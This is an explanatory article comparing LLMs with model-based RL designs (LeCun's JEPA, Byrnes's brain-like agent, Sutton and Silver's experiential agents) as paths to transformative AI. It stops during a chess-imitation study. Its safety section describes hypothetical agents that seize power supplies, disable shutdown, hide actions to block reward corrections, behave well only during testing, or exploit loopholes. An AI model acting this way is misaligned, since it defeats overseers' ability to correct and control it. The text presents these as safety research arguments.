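# Does transformative AI require model-based reinforcement learning, or can large language models get there?

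## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. In 2023, as these chatbots spread, some researchers expected that larger LLMs, with modest additions, would eventually change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Others expected LLMs to fall short and a different kind of system to bring about that change. A leading candidate was model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan.

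The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean. People have meant different things by "transformative" and by "LLMs will not get there", and the systems called "LLMs" have changed a good deal since 2023.

### How developers built a language model in 2023

The work had two stages. In the first, developers cut a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the error falls from about 1.39 to about 0.69. An optimisation procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced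 the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

The result is a base model. It writes by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding the token to the text and predicting again. Its training is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to produce what a demonstrator would produce next. The demonstrators here are the people who wrote the training text. This stage rewards true or useful sentences only to the extent that they are common in that text.

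The second stage, which took far less computation than the first, turned the base model into an assistant. Developers usually began by training it on good answers that people had written. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, and developers trained a second network to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the LLM so that its answers scored higher with this second network, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it had answered before this step. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

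After training, an LLM's weights stayed fixed. It could still use new information in its input, such as a document or a few worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. It could also write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, which often helped with problems of several steps. But the LLMs of 2023 did not do continual learning, in which a system builds up new knowledge and skill throughout its use.

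### Reinforcement learning, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that selects actions in each state. Its value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state, or from an action in that state, usually with later rewards counting for less. Next-token training supplies the right answer, the token the human writer used, every time, whereas an RL agent finds out only how good the outcome was, so it has to try different actions to find good ones.

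Many RL systems split the work between an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. After each step the critic computes

error = reward + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

where V is the critic's estimate of future reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. A positive error means that things went better than the estimate. Training then makes the actor more likely to repeat the action and raises the critic's estimate for the old state.

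None of this requires the agent to predict what its actions will lead to. Model-free RL makes no such predictions and learns directly which actions bring reward. Model-based RL uses a world model, a learned predictor of how a situation changes, especially in response to an action.

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two doors. The left door pays 1 and the right door pays 5. After long experience a model-free agent has stored a value of 1 for the left door and 5 for the right, and it always takes the door with the higher value. Then the right door stops paying. The agent opens it, receives 0, and revises the stored value by the rule

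new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

where 0.1 is the learning rate. With a reward of 0, every try leaves nine tenths of the old value: 4.5 after the first, 4.05 after the second. After 15 tries the value is 5 × 0.9^15 = 1.03, still above the left door's 1. After 16 it is 5 × 0.9^16 = 0.93, and only then does the agent prefer the left door. It has earned nothing for 16 rounds.

A model-based agent stores a prediction of what lies behind each door. If it sees someone empty the right-hand room, it changes only its prediction for that room, compares the expected outcomes (1 for the left door, 0 for the right) and takes the left door on the next round. Planning here means choosing by comparing predicted consequences. The agent can also practice by running imagined rounds in its world model and updating its stored values from them.

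The example slightly overstates the model-based agent's advantage. It assumes that the agent learns of the change without opening the door; an agent that had to open the door to find out would waste at least one try. A model-free agent with a learning rate of 1 would also switch after one try, though it would overreact to every unlucky draw in a game of chance. Most environments are also much harder to predict than two rooms, and planning with a bad model produces bad choices. Still, the model-free agent can correct its value for the right door only by opening that door, whereas the model-based agent can use any information about what the door leads to.

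An LLM from 2023 fits neither description neatly. If its input stated that the right door no longer led to a reward, it would very probably answer "left" at once, through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. Part of the dispute is whether it would reach that answer by predicting consequences or by continuing a familiar pattern of text.

### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that began using the term in 2016. Open Philanthropy found that most readers took this to mean something much smaller, and responded with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the first industrial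 revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. The full effect need not arrive at once. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual impact may already have been assured, although most of it still lay ahead.

A technology can therefore be very important without meeting the threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent but would still change society far less than an industrial revolution.

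Transformative AI is also different from human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry on a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, points out that AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effect on the world. A system with large gaps in its abilities might transform the economy through the things it does well, and a system that matched people at everything but cost more than they do might change little. The entry also quotes a more detailed definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. One way for an AI to meet that definition is to perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology. A third and more demanding term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Sceptics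 of LLMs often switch between the three terms, but a good argument that LLMs will not become superintelligent may leave open whether they will be transformative.

### Byrnes's statement of the claim

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) named and defined the sceptical position in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, posted on 27 April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Byrnes assumes that transformative AI will come eventually and asks what kind of algorithm it will be. He labelled the possibilities A to F in a diagram. *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023), a digest from the same week, condensed them to three: an LLM, something similar to or involving LLMs, or a quite different algorithm. Remarks in Byrnes's text and footnotes allow a more detailed reconstruction, though the entry for F is inferred by elimination.

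| Category | Form of transformative AI | Byrnes's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | LLMs; in A, scaling them up is essentially enough | Unlikely, mainly for theoretical reasons |
| C | Systems similar to LLMs or with an LLM as a part | Unlikely, but too broad to dismiss with confidence |
| D | Other deep neural networks | No separate estimate |
| E | Neural networks that are not "deep" in the usual sense, as in the brain | The most likely |
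| F | Whatever remains, presumably AI without neural networks | Negligible |

An "LLM plateau-ist", in Byrnes's definition, is someone who thinks that A and B, and usually C as well, will stop improving before they reach transformative levels. Byrnes counted himself as one. He divided the reasons for the view into theoretical and empirical. Someone with theoretical reasons thinks LLMs have the wrong design for certain things that transformative AI must do. Someone with empirical reasons is unimpressed by existing LLMs and expects the world to run short of data or computing power before better ones get far enough. The difference affects what should change a person's mind, because a new supply of data or a training method that needs less computing power would answer the empirical worry but not the theoretical one.

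*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* states the claim without arguing for it. Byrnes declined to make the case in public because he thought it would be bad for transformative AI to arrive soon. Publishing his ideas about what LLMs lack might hasten its arrival if they were right, and nothing would be lost by withholding them if they were wrong. This reasoning is coherent, but readers are left with few premises to check.

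In replies under the post, Byrnes wrote that RL was necessary for dangerous levels of capability. He did not count human feedback because it was "just a fine-tuning step", whereas RL is far more central in the brain. He added that AI researchers had tried for decades, without success, to get flexible hierarchical planning (breaking large goals into smaller ones) to work well. In his view, LLMs had succeeded largely by giving up on RL. He also said that he used GPT-4 for little beyond copyediting and that his record as a forecaster was "basically nonexistent". His scepticism came from theory, above all from ideas about how the brain learns.

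In June 2026 Byrnes added a note at the top of the post that stood by the substance but withdrew the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before it, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. Similarly, he argued, LLMs might keep improving at some things indefinitely but would always be bad at certain other things that are necessary for transformative AI. He wrote that one could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine will never get past 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

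The correction makes the position clearer but harder to test. Steady progress by LLMs counted against the claim under the 2023 wording, but under the 2026 wording it counts only if it reaches the "other things", which the note does not list. Byrnes (2025) gave one concrete test in an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, where he predicted that LLMs would never be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. An LLM that did so would refute him. The failure of LLMs to do so yet is weaker evidence for his view, since a system might fail for years and then succeed.

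### Three readings of the claim

"LLMs will not get there" can mean that LLMs can never be transformative, whatever anyone does with them. *Foom & Doom 1* comes close to this. Byrnes wrote there that LLMs would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", even with images and sound added to their training data, further RL or supporting software. His claim there is about superintelligence, and the 2026 note extends it to transformative AI.

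It can also mean that another design will reach transformative AI first, which may be true even if LLMs would have reached it eventually. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* offers this version in a footnote as a weaker substitute for the main definition, requiring only that LLMs slow down enough for some other path to overtake them. Evidence about LLMs alone cannot settle this version, because it depends just as much on how fast other designs improve.

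The race is hard to judge if LLMs themselves discover the design that overtakes them. Those LLMs might already count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, since they would have done the scientists' work. *Foom & Doom 1* rejects the premise that LLMs would make this discovery. Byrnes expected them to help in the search for a new design only as earlier research tools did, such as the programming library PyTorch.

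The mildest reading is that LLMs need an added component. In December 2023, the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that current LLMs were not a path to superintelligence and visibly lacked "this planning piece". Howard said nearly everybody agreed on this, but he overstated the agreement. Earlier that year, Byrnes had described both the sceptical view and its opposite as mainstream. Those who agreed that something was missing also disagreed widely about how large the missing piece was. Some thought it was an extension to an LLM, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was a different architecture. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes that architecture as one that predicts abstract summaries of a situation instead of individual words or pixels.

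None of the readings says that the missing ingredient is model-based RL. That is a further claim, because someone could think that LLMs will fail because they lack continual learning or a body, and have no view about planning with a world model. The answer to "model-based RL or LLMs?" could also be "both". Byrnes, who works on the safety of model-based RL systems, noted that such a system could fall under C, D or E, and under C it might contain an LLM.

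### What "current LLM" has come to mean

The third reading has blurred the most over time, because developers did add components. In 2023, a commenter on Byrnes's post separated three claims that people tended to run together: that a bigger version of the existing recipe would never reach AGI, that no transformer (the type of network behind nearly all LLMs) trained to predict language would, and that no transformer-based language model would, however developers trained it. Evidence that the existing recipe falls short supports the first claim but leaves the last open.

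People have kept using the term "LLM" as the training methods have changed. In 2023, LLMs were trained by next-token prediction followed by human feedback. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main steps toward today's LLMs as the transformer in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought, with more computation at the time of answering, in 2024. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, largely through RL on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and have used them as agents that operate software tools over many steps.

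The phrase "current LLMs" therefore refers to a different kind of system in 2026 than it did in 2023, when Howard said that "current LLMs are not a path to superintelligence." His statement could have been true in 2023 and be false of the 2026 systems. Similarly, Byrnes's dismissal of RL as a fine-tuning step was a fair description of human feedback in 2023 but describes the later training less well. His overall claim does not depend on that dismissal, since *Foom & Doom 1* explicitly covers LLMs trained with the newer kind of RL.

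Whether these additions amount to a new design depends partly on where one draws the line. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests picturing a family tree and asking how recent an ancestor LLMs and AGI will share. The sceptics were right about a detail if that ancestor is the transformer, and about nearly everything if it is the neural network of the 1950s. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, uses a similar picture in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. Today's systems are more than a scaled-up GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's series, from 2018. Developers have changed the architecture and the data and added reasoning and agents, all along the same or neighbouring branches of the tree. Toner would ask how far the branch extends, which has the advantage of not depending on the meaning of "LLM".

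### Why the answer matters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (*Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*). Byrnes argued that whether such a pause is good depends on which letter in the table is right. If transformative AI will be an LLM (A or B), a pause in large training runs is probably good, because it delays the dangerous system and leaves more time for safety research. Under C, the pause may be good. If transformative AI lies outside C, the pause is probably counterproductive.

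The last step rests on two premises. The first is that transformative AI requires better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Byrnes thought that GPT-4's scale or much less would be plenty for the right algorithm. The second is that work on scale competes with work on algorithms for money and talent, so stopping the large runs would move both to algorithms. It would also make the frontier cheaper to reach, so a wider range of groups could compete there on ideas alone.

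A reader objected in the comments that LLMs speed up programming and research in general, including research on their successors, so a pause on LLMs would slow that research too. Byrnes accepted this as one consideration. He added that a pause would also cut the profits that companies reinvest in research, and that some algorithmic discoveries may need very large training runs. On balance he still expected a pause to increase algorithmic progress, "but I don't have great confidence". The post gives no measurements of these effects. His case that a pause would backfire depends heavily on how much LLMs accelerate research. He ranked coding assistants with ordinary productivity aids such as programming libraries, and the more they contribute beyond that, the weaker his case becomes.

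*Foom & Doom 1* extends the argument to regulation. Byrnes guessed that the eventual design would need only about as much computing power as one consumer graphics card, even for training. Tens of thousands of groups could then build transformative AI, and government monitoring of large data centres would do little to control it. If LLMs are the path, the same monitoring would cover the few companies able to build it.

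Byrnes did not think doubts about LLMs were a reason to be calm. In 2023 he was confident that transformative AI would not arrive that year, and fairly confident that it would not arrive in 2024, but he thought ten or twenty years was plenty of time for someone to invent and scale up a new technique. He also said he would worry slightly less if scaled-up LLMs were enough for transformative AI, because he expected systems centred on RL to be harder to make safe.

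## The designs proposed in place of language models

Researchers who doubted LLMs had other designs in mind, three of which recur throughout the dispute. LeCun proposed an agent that learns mainly by watching and acts by planning. Byrnes expects an agent organised like the brain. The RL researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver want agents that learn from the results of their own actions. All three designs include a world model, but the researchers disagree about how much an agent should learn from reward. In 2023 none of the designs existed as a working general-purpose system.

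### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) starts from how quickly people learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. A system that learns by RL may need thousands of trials to discover that a car skids if it takes a bend too fast, whereas the teenager can predict the skid from a general sense of how objects move. Infants seem to pick up that sense largely by observation, before they can act much on the world. LeCun wants machines to learn most of what they know by observation too.

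The proposed agent has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the agent's sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts the states that a series of actions would lead to.
- The cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is, which LeCun calls its energy.
- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states, with their costs.
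- The configurator adjusts the other five to the task at hand.

The cost of a state is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix and learning cannot alter. Damage or a low battery raises it, for example, and satisfying curiosity lowers it. TC is a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Both are weighted sums of smaller terms, and the configurator can change the weights to direct the agent toward a subgoal.

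The agent can act in two ways. In "Mode-1" a policy maps the current state straight to an action, with no prediction. In "Mode-2" the agent plans. The world model predicts each state from the one before it, and the cost module adds up the costs along the way:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Here a[t] is the action at step t. The actor searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes F, carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again.

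For example, suppose a cart at position 0 on a track should get to position 4 and can move at most 2 per step. The cost of each position it reaches is the squared distance from 4. A plan to move 1 and then 1 passes through positions 1 and 2, for a total cost of 9 + 4 = 13. Lengthening the first move would bring both positions closer to the goal, while lengthening the second would bring only the last one closer. The cost at first falls at a rate of 10 per unit added to the first move and 4 per unit added to the second, so the actor lengthens both, the first one faster. Before the cart moves at all, the actor settles on moves of 2 and 2, which pass through positions 2 and 4, for a total cost of 4 + 0 = 4.

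The actor can calculate those rates because every module is differentiable, which means one can compute how a small change in a module's input changes its output. A model-free agent has no such formula for the outside world, so it must estimate the rates by trying different actions. LeCun's agent would use search instead when the choices are discrete, such as turning left or right at a fork.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and LeCun traces it to the 1950s. His version differs mainly in that the agent learns the world model and the critic from data. Planning is slow, and since the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one task at a time. LeCun would therefore train the Mode-1 policy to copy the results of Mode-2 planning, so that the agent can eventually use a skill without planning.

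An LLM from 2023 resembles Mode-1. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) points out that such models spend a fixed amount of computation on each token and do not plan their answers. He had gone further in his 2022 paper, calling it "essentially impossible" to give them a goal on the fly. Chatbots do accept typed instructions, so the claim makes more sense if a goal means a cost that the system can test candidate actions against, rather than a sentence that influences what it writes next.

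### Predicting the gist instead of the details

An LLM can represent uncertainty easily because its vocabulary is finite, so it can give each possible next token a probability. This doesn't work for video because nobody can list every possible next second. LeCun (2022) explained in the talk *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* that a network forced to output a single prediction tends to produce a blurry average of all the plausible ones. Most of the detail in a video is also useless for an agent to predict, such as the texture of a carpet or the movement of each leaf on a tree.

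LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers s_x that summarises it. Another turns the later scene y into a summary s_y. A predictor then tries to get from the first summary to the second, and training reduces the error

E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the distance between the actual and predicted summaries, and z stands for whatever the present does not reveal. If x is a film of a car approaching a fork in the road, the summaries might record the car's position and speed and leave out the trees. The value of z would say whether the car goes left or right, and by varying z the predictor can produce both futures.

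If training only minimized the error, both encoders could ignore the scene and always output the same numbers. The error would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, training must also maximize the information that s_x and s_y carry about their scenes. It must limit the information in z too, since otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from z. VICReg, one method for keeping the summaries informative, requires each number in a summary to vary from scene to scene and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

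LeCun would stack several of these predictors, with higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. The MIT slides use the example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimizes the distance to Paris, and its plan includes being at the airport. Getting to the airport becomes the goal for the level below, which compares taking a taxi with taking a train. An even lower level plans how to get down to the street. People have long designed such hierarchies by hand, but LeCun wants the system to learn the levels itself.

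In the 2022 paper, LeCun said he did not know whether a hierarchical JEPA could learn the right abstractions from video. He called the configurator the most mysterious part, because nothing in the proposal explains how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. He expected the work to take many years. Meta has since made progress on learning from video with V-JEPA 2, which learned well enough to plan simple robot movements, but that does not show how a system would find the subgoals of a long and unfamiliar task.

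### A world model with as little reinforcement learning as possible

LeCun proposes keeping the model in "model-based RL" but dropping most of the RL. In his MIT slides, he recommends abandoning RL in favour of model-predictive control, and using RL only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

A reward gives the learner little information. In his physics talk, LeCun estimated it at a few bits for some of the examples, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits per example when people supply labels and millions when the system predicts missing parts of a video. These figures are rough, and information about irrelevant details, such as carpet texture, is worth little. Still, an agent that learns about the world by predicting it needs far fewer trials than one that learns everything from reward.

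Byrnes nevertheless describes LeCun's design as an example of model-based RL. The label is reasonable, since the agent has an actor and a critic, and LeCun compares the critic's training with that of an established RL method. But he changes the source of the feedback and how much of the learning depends on it. In most RL, the reward comes from the environment and the agent does not know the function behind it. LeCun's agent contains its cost function and can apply it to imagined states, and it learns most of its weights through prediction. If his design succeeded, that would therefore support world models and planning, but it would be weak evidence that AI needs more RL.

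The design can also include an LLM. In the dialogue system sketched in the MIT slides, a planner searches for an abstract representation of a good answer, and an LLM then turns it into words. This version would fall under C in Byrnes's table. The overlap is often hard to see in public arguments between LeCun and the defenders of LLMs.

### Byrnes's brain-like agent

Byrnes starts from a theory that divides the brain into two parts. In Byrnes's series of posts, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, the "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns from scratch during life. The rest is the "Steering Subsystem". According to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in the magazine Asterisk about this and related theories, the Steering Subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning.

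In the AI version, the world model, actor and critic are learned, and programmers write the reward function. When the agent considers a plan, the world model predicts the outcome and the critic estimates how rewarding it would be. The actor learns to favour plans with high estimates. Once the agent acts, the reward it receives corrects the critic's estimate.

When the agent chooses an action, then, the critic matters more than the reward function. Byrnes (2026) argues in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that, in most versions of model-based RL, a part of the reward function that has never been active does not affect the agent's current preferences. For example, if the reward function penalises a kind of harm the agent has never caused, the critic cannot have learned about the penalty. LeCun's agent might do better here because it can apply its intrinsic cost to a predicted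 state before that state occurs, as long as the cost module recognises the harm in the prediction.

Byrnes thinks that LLMs lack this way of arriving at good actions. He thinks their choices still come mostly from imitating human-written text, even after the newer kinds of RL. The agent he has in mind could start with random weights and learn, through its own trials and plans, to build a billion-dollar company, which he expects LLMs never to do. People have built such companies without a record of anyone doing the same thing before, so Byrnes takes the brain as proof that an algorithm of this kind exists.

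Byrnes's proposal is much less specific than LeCun's. Nobody has invented the algorithm, and he withholds his ideas about the missing parts for the safety reasons already described. In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, a talk from March 2023, he said it was very likely that the world would end up with "brain-like AGI", but he did not argue for it there. His proposal is therefore a prediction about the general type of system, and his main support for it is the human brain.

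### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. For example, a squirrel that has to find enough food needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away from them. On this view, an agent that is good enough at pursuing a single reward in a rich environment will acquire perception, memory and social skill without needing a separate goal for each.

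"Reward is enough" did not propose a particular algorithm or promise that the agent would learn in a reasonable number of trials. LeCun criticized it on the second point. In a section of his 2022 paper called "Reward is not enough", he argues that reward teaches an agent relatively little if the agent learns its world model by predicting what it observes. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because the need to earn reward may explain why an agent has to see well, even if reward is a very slow way to teach it to see.

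*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, turns the general idea into a twelve-step research programme. Its agent has four parts: perception, policies, value functions and a model of what its actions lead to. The agent sets itself subtasks, learns a skill for each, learns the effects of each skill, and uses that knowledge to plan. This is model-based RL in the full sense. The agent has no separate training phase. Every part keeps learning at every moment, which is the agent's clearest difference from an LLM with fixed weights.

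In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that training LLMs to imitate human data was approaching its limit in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, because developers had used or would soon use most of the good data, and because that data doesn't contain new discoveries. Future agents would instead learn from experience over months or years. These agents would act through computers and machines as well as conversation, and their rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. They would also plan with a world model instead of reasoning only as people do in text.

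AlphaProof, one of the essay's main examples, is a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems that began with a pretrained language model. It trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced some 100 million more through RL, using a proof checker to identify which were correct. Silver and Sutton could fairly claim it as a success for learning from experience, but it also shows that developers can add such learning to a language model without starting again.

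### The Munk debate and the companies that followed

LeCun defended his design before a large audience on 22 June 2023, at a Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post about the event.

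The motion did not mention LLMs, but the speakers kept returning to them. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, in large part because of LLMs. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but through research like his own and not through LLMs. Mitchell thought that LLMs had fundamental limits and that LeCun's programme would also fail, so dangerous AI was not coming in the foreseeable future. These are Byrnes's paraphrases, and he sided with Bengio and Tegmark. However, his paraphrase of LeCun is consistent with LeCun's slides from the following month, in which LeCun predicted human-level AI in "years to decades" and said that scaling up LLMs would not lead there.

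Mitchell's position is easy to overlook in a dispute between two camps. If she was right, every failure of an LLM could be real without being evidence for model-based RL. Byrnes agreed with her about LLMs but objected to her confidence about other approaches. He wrote that other researchers were working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body, and that nobody could be 99% sure that none of them would succeed within 30 years.

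In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun still said that larger LLMs alone would never match human intelligence: "This is just not going to happen." He then left Meta and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build systems around world models. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which works on RL agents that learn from their own experience. Each company raised about a billion dollars in 2026. Investors evidently take both designs seriously, but the funding doesn't show that either design works.

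In October 2026 LeCun said that LLMs were suited to coding and mathematics but not to the physical world. This is a narrower criticism than he made in 2023, when the MIT slides listed help with writing code among the strengths of LLMs but "reasoning, planning, math" among their weaknesses. His theory best supports the criticism he has kept, because code and proofs consist of discrete symbols and a computer can check them, while video and touch are continuous and full of detail that no one can predict. But his concession matters to whether LLMs can lead to transformative AI, because AI research is itself largely code and mathematics, and a system confined to those fields might still help to build one with broader abilities.

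### The safety objection

Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to make model-based RL safe. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he applies this objection to the intrinsic cost module. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible intrinsic costs. Byrnes points out that an agent that must keep its battery charged has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to take away people's ability to hurt it. Leaving out these drives would not solve the problem, because an agent can achieve almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell, more easily if it has resources and no one can switch it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

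LeCun also suggested social drives, such as pleasure in other people's joy, but only in a few phrases, so Byrnes invented a concrete version to examine. In it, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, praising the robot, or in pain. A network learns to predict the scores, and the designers freeze it and install it in the cost module. The robot could then strap people to beds and keep them on a heroin drip so that they thank it deliriously all day. The network might give this scene the highest score, because the robot has company and praise and sees no pain.

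The argument applies beyond this extreme example. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people scored, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any that the agent has tried, so both will make mistakes. An agent that picks plans at random would rarely run into those mistakes, but a planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to find terrible plans whose cost has been underestimated. A better planner is more likely to find them.

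A commenter replied that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's summaries, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might help somewhat. But people would then have to score lists of numbers that they cannot read, and the meaning of those numbers would shift as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply, suggests changing the architecture instead. Byrnes acknowledged that he was criticising his own reconstruction of the cost module, since LeCun never specified it. He thought the omission was itself the problem, because work on a new intelligent species should stop until someone knows how to make it care about people.

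LeCun gives his general answer to such worries in the MIT slides. His agents would have "guardrail" costs, fixed terms that penalise harm at every step and every level of a plan. Designers would get the objectives right through trial and error in isolated test systems. He argues that societies already design objectives for people and powerful organisations through law-making. He also holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that police AI systems would defeat those used by criminals.

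Guardrails would give the agent an explicit check on predicted consequences before it acts, which a 2023 chatbot did not have. But the guardrail has to recognise harm in an unfamiliar predicted state, which is the difficulty Byrnes started from. His argument also does not assume a desire to dominate, since an agent with an ordinary goal can have reasons to seek power. Testing in isolation works only if a bad agent shows its faults there, and a capable planner might behave well until it is released. After the Munk debate, Byrnes responded to the idea of AI police by arguing that good AI cannot restrain bad AI if no one knows how to build good AI.

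In an April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes argued that their proposal also left the alignment problem unsolved. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* suggests a reward function in which a network combines measurements from the world, and people's feedback adjusts how it combines them. If an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes reasoned that an agent able to plan far ahead would see the correction coming, and that its current goals would give it a reason to prevent it, for example by hiding what it was doing.

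By July 2026 Byrnes had extended the objection to every system that chooses its actions through RL or through search with a model. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* cites a program for playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. Through evolutionary training, the program came to play a move very far away, which crashed the opposing program and counted as a win. In a game, the programmer can fix the loophole and run the training again. Byrnes thinks this method will fail once agents can foresee the fix. He also thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains run on RL and most people are not ruthless. He mostly exempts LLMs from the warning because their behaviour still comes mainly from imitation. The exemption applies less as developers produce more of that behaviour through RL.

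## Arguments about what a system trained to predict text can do

The case for a different design would be much stronger if training on text had limits that no amount of data or computing power could remove. Critics of LLMs proposed three such limits in 2023: an imitator cannot surpass the people it imitates, small errors build up until a long answer fails, and a network that does the same amount of computation for every token cannot reason at length. Some defenders answered these objections and also tried to calculate how much scaling would be enough.

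### The imitation ceiling

Next-token training is a form of imitation, so it seems that an LLM could at best match people. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

Sutskever disagreed. If the network is capable enough, he said, one can ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. There may be no such person, but the network could extrapolate from what it has learned about ordinary people. He argued that predicting a token accurately requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", including the writer's thoughts and feelings. He thought this approach would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Earlier that month, he had similarly told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that training a network to predict the next word accurately amounts to learning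 a world model (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example that year of a list in which each entry shows the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factor it. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the writers. It may not find the better method, though, and nobody expects an LLM to learn to factor very large numbers this way. Sutskever's extrapolation is less secure. Ordinary authors wrote most of the stories about geniuses, so a request for a genius's answer might produce an ordinary author's idea of what a genius would say.

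Chess allows a cleaner test, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The networks received neither the board position nor the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. The first two reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

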